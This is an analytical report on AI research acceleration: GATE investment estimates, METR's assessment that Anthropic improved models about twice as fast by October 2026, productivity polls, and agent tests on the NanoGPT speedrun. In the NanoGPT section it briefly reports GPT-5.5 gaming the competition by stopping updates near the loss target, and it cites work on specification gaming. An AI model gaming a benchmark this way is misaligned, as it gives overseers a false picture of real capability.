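Whether time horizon keeps doubling about every 200 days thus depends on the feedback loop, even though compute grows equally fast in both scenarios. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that such a loop has a roughly even chance of happening. They think algorithms can still improve a lot, since language models seem to need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

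Their largest figures are for total AI research effort, which also depends on how many copies of a model can run. Including 2.5-fold annual growth in inference compute, they expect this effort to grow at least 12-fold a year without the loop and 50-fold with it. These rates measure the amount of work more than the ability of the best model. A million AI researchers would help less if they all had to wait for the same chips to run experiments.

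The averages also don't show when the growth would happen. If developers reached the 10,000-fold limit early in the decade, training compute could grow faster than the 200-day pace for several years and then almost stop.

### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, makes growth in compute depend on its economic value. It has three parts:

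- Investment buys chips and data centers, and pays for research that improves hardware and algorithms.
- More effective compute for training and inference lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
- AI and human workers produce output, part of which goes back into investment.

An imaginary planner chooses investment levels to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. In the basic version of the model, the planner knows exactly how much each investment will achieve.

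*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do most of their work, reaching that point a few years sooner would be worth a huge expense. Economic growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do only 30% of tasks.

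Actual AI capital spending is about $1 trillion in 2026. Edelman and Ho, in their Epoch AI article on lead times, call the $25 trillion result dubious because real investors cannot be sure of the returns.

Potlogea and Ho tested whether uncertainty could explain the gap. They assumed that the planner faced a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and that investors receive only part of the benefits of research. The best level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above real spending. They suggest other possible reasons for the gap, such as expected regulation or taxes and the cost of robots for physical work, but do not know which matters most. They think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

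The gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but noted that real companies, unlike the model's planner, face distorted incentives. Some discourage investment, while competition for a future monopoly can encourage too much. He also criticized the model for fixing the relationship between human and AI work, which is likely to change as AI improves. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model leaves out limits on data and differences in how algorithms perform at different scales.

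Even spending on GATE's scale would not support the 200-day pace for long. At that pace, investment would have to grow from $1 trillion to $25 trillion in less than four years. If investment then grew only as fast as the economy, which GATE predicts by default will grow 23% in 2027, and price-performance kept improving 49% a year, new compute capacity would double about every 420 days. More hardware research could improve chips faster than this, but only up to a limit. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the 23% prediction extremely unlikely.

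## Evidence from AI companies that AI speeds up its own development

If AI systems can find better algorithms and chip designs, performance could keep doubling after growth in spending slows. Suppose chip spending stays constant while price-performance keeps improving 49% a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the effective compute that a year's spending buys doubles about every 290 days. If AI doubled that pace, to 1.6-fold every six months, this effective compute would double about every 190 days.

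Most of the evidence so far concerns software and training methods. Better chip designs would take longer to help, because manufacturers have to produce the chips and developers have to install them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed study so far of whether AI speeds up its own development, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

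METR concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

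Part of the evidence comes from unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic published earlier because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

On this kind of index, a steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. If that relationship still holds, progress at 1.9 times the old speed would shorten the time horizon's doubling time from 131 days to about 69. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would give a doubling time of 101 to 44 days. No one can check this directly, because METR's published time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours.

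METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which counts against Todd's suggestion that an unusually large training run explained the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. He had noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it might be five times as large.

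If growth in training compute did not speed up, something else must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Anthropic's growth rates are not public, but typical industry figures show how large the change would have to be. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, and ability depends on their product. For progress to run 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold a year, which is more than three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. That is possible, but training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index could also have raised scores without such a large general improvement in algorithms.

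METR also looked for limits in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it got more information. Twelve months is also less than two doublings at the 200-day pace, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether the pace can last for many years.

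CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's researchers still mainly use AI as an assistant. It also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training.

### How reliable the estimate is

Outsiders cannot check most of the study. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

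Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the information is commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

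Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. But METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

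METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Zvi. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The estimate depends on how METR analyzes the data. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative choices, and 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons why this figure is lower: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later models' gains look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

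The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best, so it may exaggerate improvement in research that depends on judgment. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of ability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, a new kind of model that people developed, rather than to AI doing research. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the acceleration as of October 2026.

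### Staff estimates, code and agent use

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

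The two can differ so much because coding is only part of a project. For example, if coding took half of a project's working time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole project takes 54% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Faster coding alone could never make the project more than twice as fast, because the other half of the work would still take as long.

People can also mean different things by a productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from Redwood Research, examines Anthropic's earlier estimate of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that AI is as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the article, this is very unlikely.

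A broader survey by METR (2026) got lower estimates. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Code output has grown faster still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Notes* summarize an argument by METR's Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that individual researchers' productivity has more than doubled.

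OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has doubled about every month, measured at the API prices that outside customers pay. At that rate, usage would grow about 95-fold in 200 days, so this growth cannot continue for long. The figure measures how much AI work the company uses, not how much research that work produces. Researchers can raise the figure by running more agents in parallel, choosing a more expensive model or letting agents retry failed tasks.

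A randomized experiment could avoid some of these problems. In November, METR piloted one in which participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to measure how much the better model helps. But such a test measures how well individuals do on one task, not how fast a company works.

### What agents achieve alone on NanoGPT

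METR's expenditure-horizon test is narrower, measuring only the progress that agents make on a training program without human help. METR gave each agent 32 H100s and up to five days to spend a $10,000 budget, which covered chips and model use. The agents started from the March 2026 NanoGPT speedrun record, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds.

The gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5 are roughly what people achieve with one or two accepted contributions. Both models' programs were still slower than the record in July. Because training times vary, METR repeated promising runs more than 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then disappeared.

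Some of the remaining gains would be of little use outside the competition. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the competition's target. The competition's maintainer would reject such tricks but accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He thought the agents were mostly adjusting settings, although GPT-5.5 also found a better way to load the data.

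To calculate the expenditure horizon, METR assumed that each 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human labor. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Agents are worth using only for very small budgets if people can make improvements cheaply, but they are more cost-effective than people for budgets up to at least about $9,000 if improvements made by people are expensive.

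These small gains are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic. METR's test leaves out people working with agents, which is how Anthropic mostly uses AI. The March record already included at least one improvement written by AI, so agents may have found some of the easiest improvements before the test began. Frontier developers also work on much larger models and on many tasks besides the first stage of training.

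However, METR points out that agents may already know some useful ideas from published papers or code, so even a real improvement doesn't necessarily show that they can invent new methods.

Newer models may do better. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar competition to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Anthropic's Fable achieved the best result, partly by changing how the program uses the chips. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small changes, such as shortening the training schedule.

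### Whether scarce compute would stop the feedback loop

Researchers disagree about how far better AI and faster research can reinforce each other if chips for experiments are scarce. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about whether automated research would lead to rapid acceleration.

The best argument that compute will stop the loop is that nobody can tell whether a training method works without trying it, however many methods AI researchers propose. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods help much more at large scale. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and a developer's largest run grows fivefold a year while its experiment compute grows 3.5-fold, the developer can run 30% fewer useful experiments each year than the year before.

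Agents can also use a lot of compute for each improvement. In METR's NanoGPT test, experiments took up about 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, or up to $9,000 for one agent. Two leading human contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of their records. METR thinks its setup made the agents wasteful, so their efficiency may be easy to improve.

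Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the argument to METR's study. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments as well. This could happen without faster growth in training compute, the only kind of compute growth that METR confidently rules out as the cause. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

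software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labor and R&D compute grow by the same factor, compute provides 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Removing 45% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44%. Tadepalli also finds a share below 50% and concludes that limiting R&D compute would be an effective way to slow AI progress.

The best argument against a compute limit is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that scarce chips would slow the feedback loop but might not stop it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a small example, a training run is now 33 times as fast as in May 2024, so the same eight chips can test about 33 times as many ideas in a day. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

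Forethought considers training time another obstacle. If each generation of models takes three months to train, a developer can complete only about four generations a year, however good its ideas are. More efficient algorithms could also shorten training, but only if the developer does not use the gain to train a larger model instead.

Because the speedrun's target never changes, it fits Forethought's argument unusually well. Frontier developers, by contrast, keep aiming for better models, so they often use efficiency gains for larger runs. METR saw no sign that experiment compute would block progress at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic's compute is growing quickly, so this finding is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

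Researchers could tell which side is right only by observing a developer that uses far more AI labor while its compute for experiments stays fixed. The table shows how fast research would become under Greenblatt's formula and under the previous section's formula, in which ρ describes how easily labor and compute can replace each other.

| Increase in research labor | Greenblatt's formula | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
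|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 3.0× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 12.6× | 6.0× | 2.0× |

With four times as much labor, the predictions differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. With 100 times as much, progress would be either about twice as fast or more than 12 times as fast. In practice, compute for experiments will keep growing, and analysts would need to know by how much. METR had access to Anthropic's data on its compute and algorithmic efficiency, but the data are not public.

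### A single speed-up or continuing acceleration

Doubling the speed of progress once does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. If a quantity doubles every 200 days and its growth rate then doubles, it will double every 100 days, which is still exponential growth. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling would have to take less time than the one before.

The next table compares the two, both starting from a doubling time of 200 days. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one, a rate chosen for illustration.

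| Days from start | Doublings at the 200-day pace | After a single speed-up | With continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 1,800 | 9 | 18 | 22 |

The single speed-up produces more progress for more than four years. The accelerating path then overtakes it and would reach infinitely many doublings by day 2,000, so some limit would have to stop it before then.

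METR's comparison of progress before and after October 2025 cannot show whether progress sped up once or will keep accelerating. A single speed-up would make sense if AI mainly helps with tasks such as coding and the gain levels off once researchers use it for all of them. Progress will keep accelerating only if each new model speeds up research enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

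Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. He finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR thinks further progress could bring even faster acceleration, but warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks.
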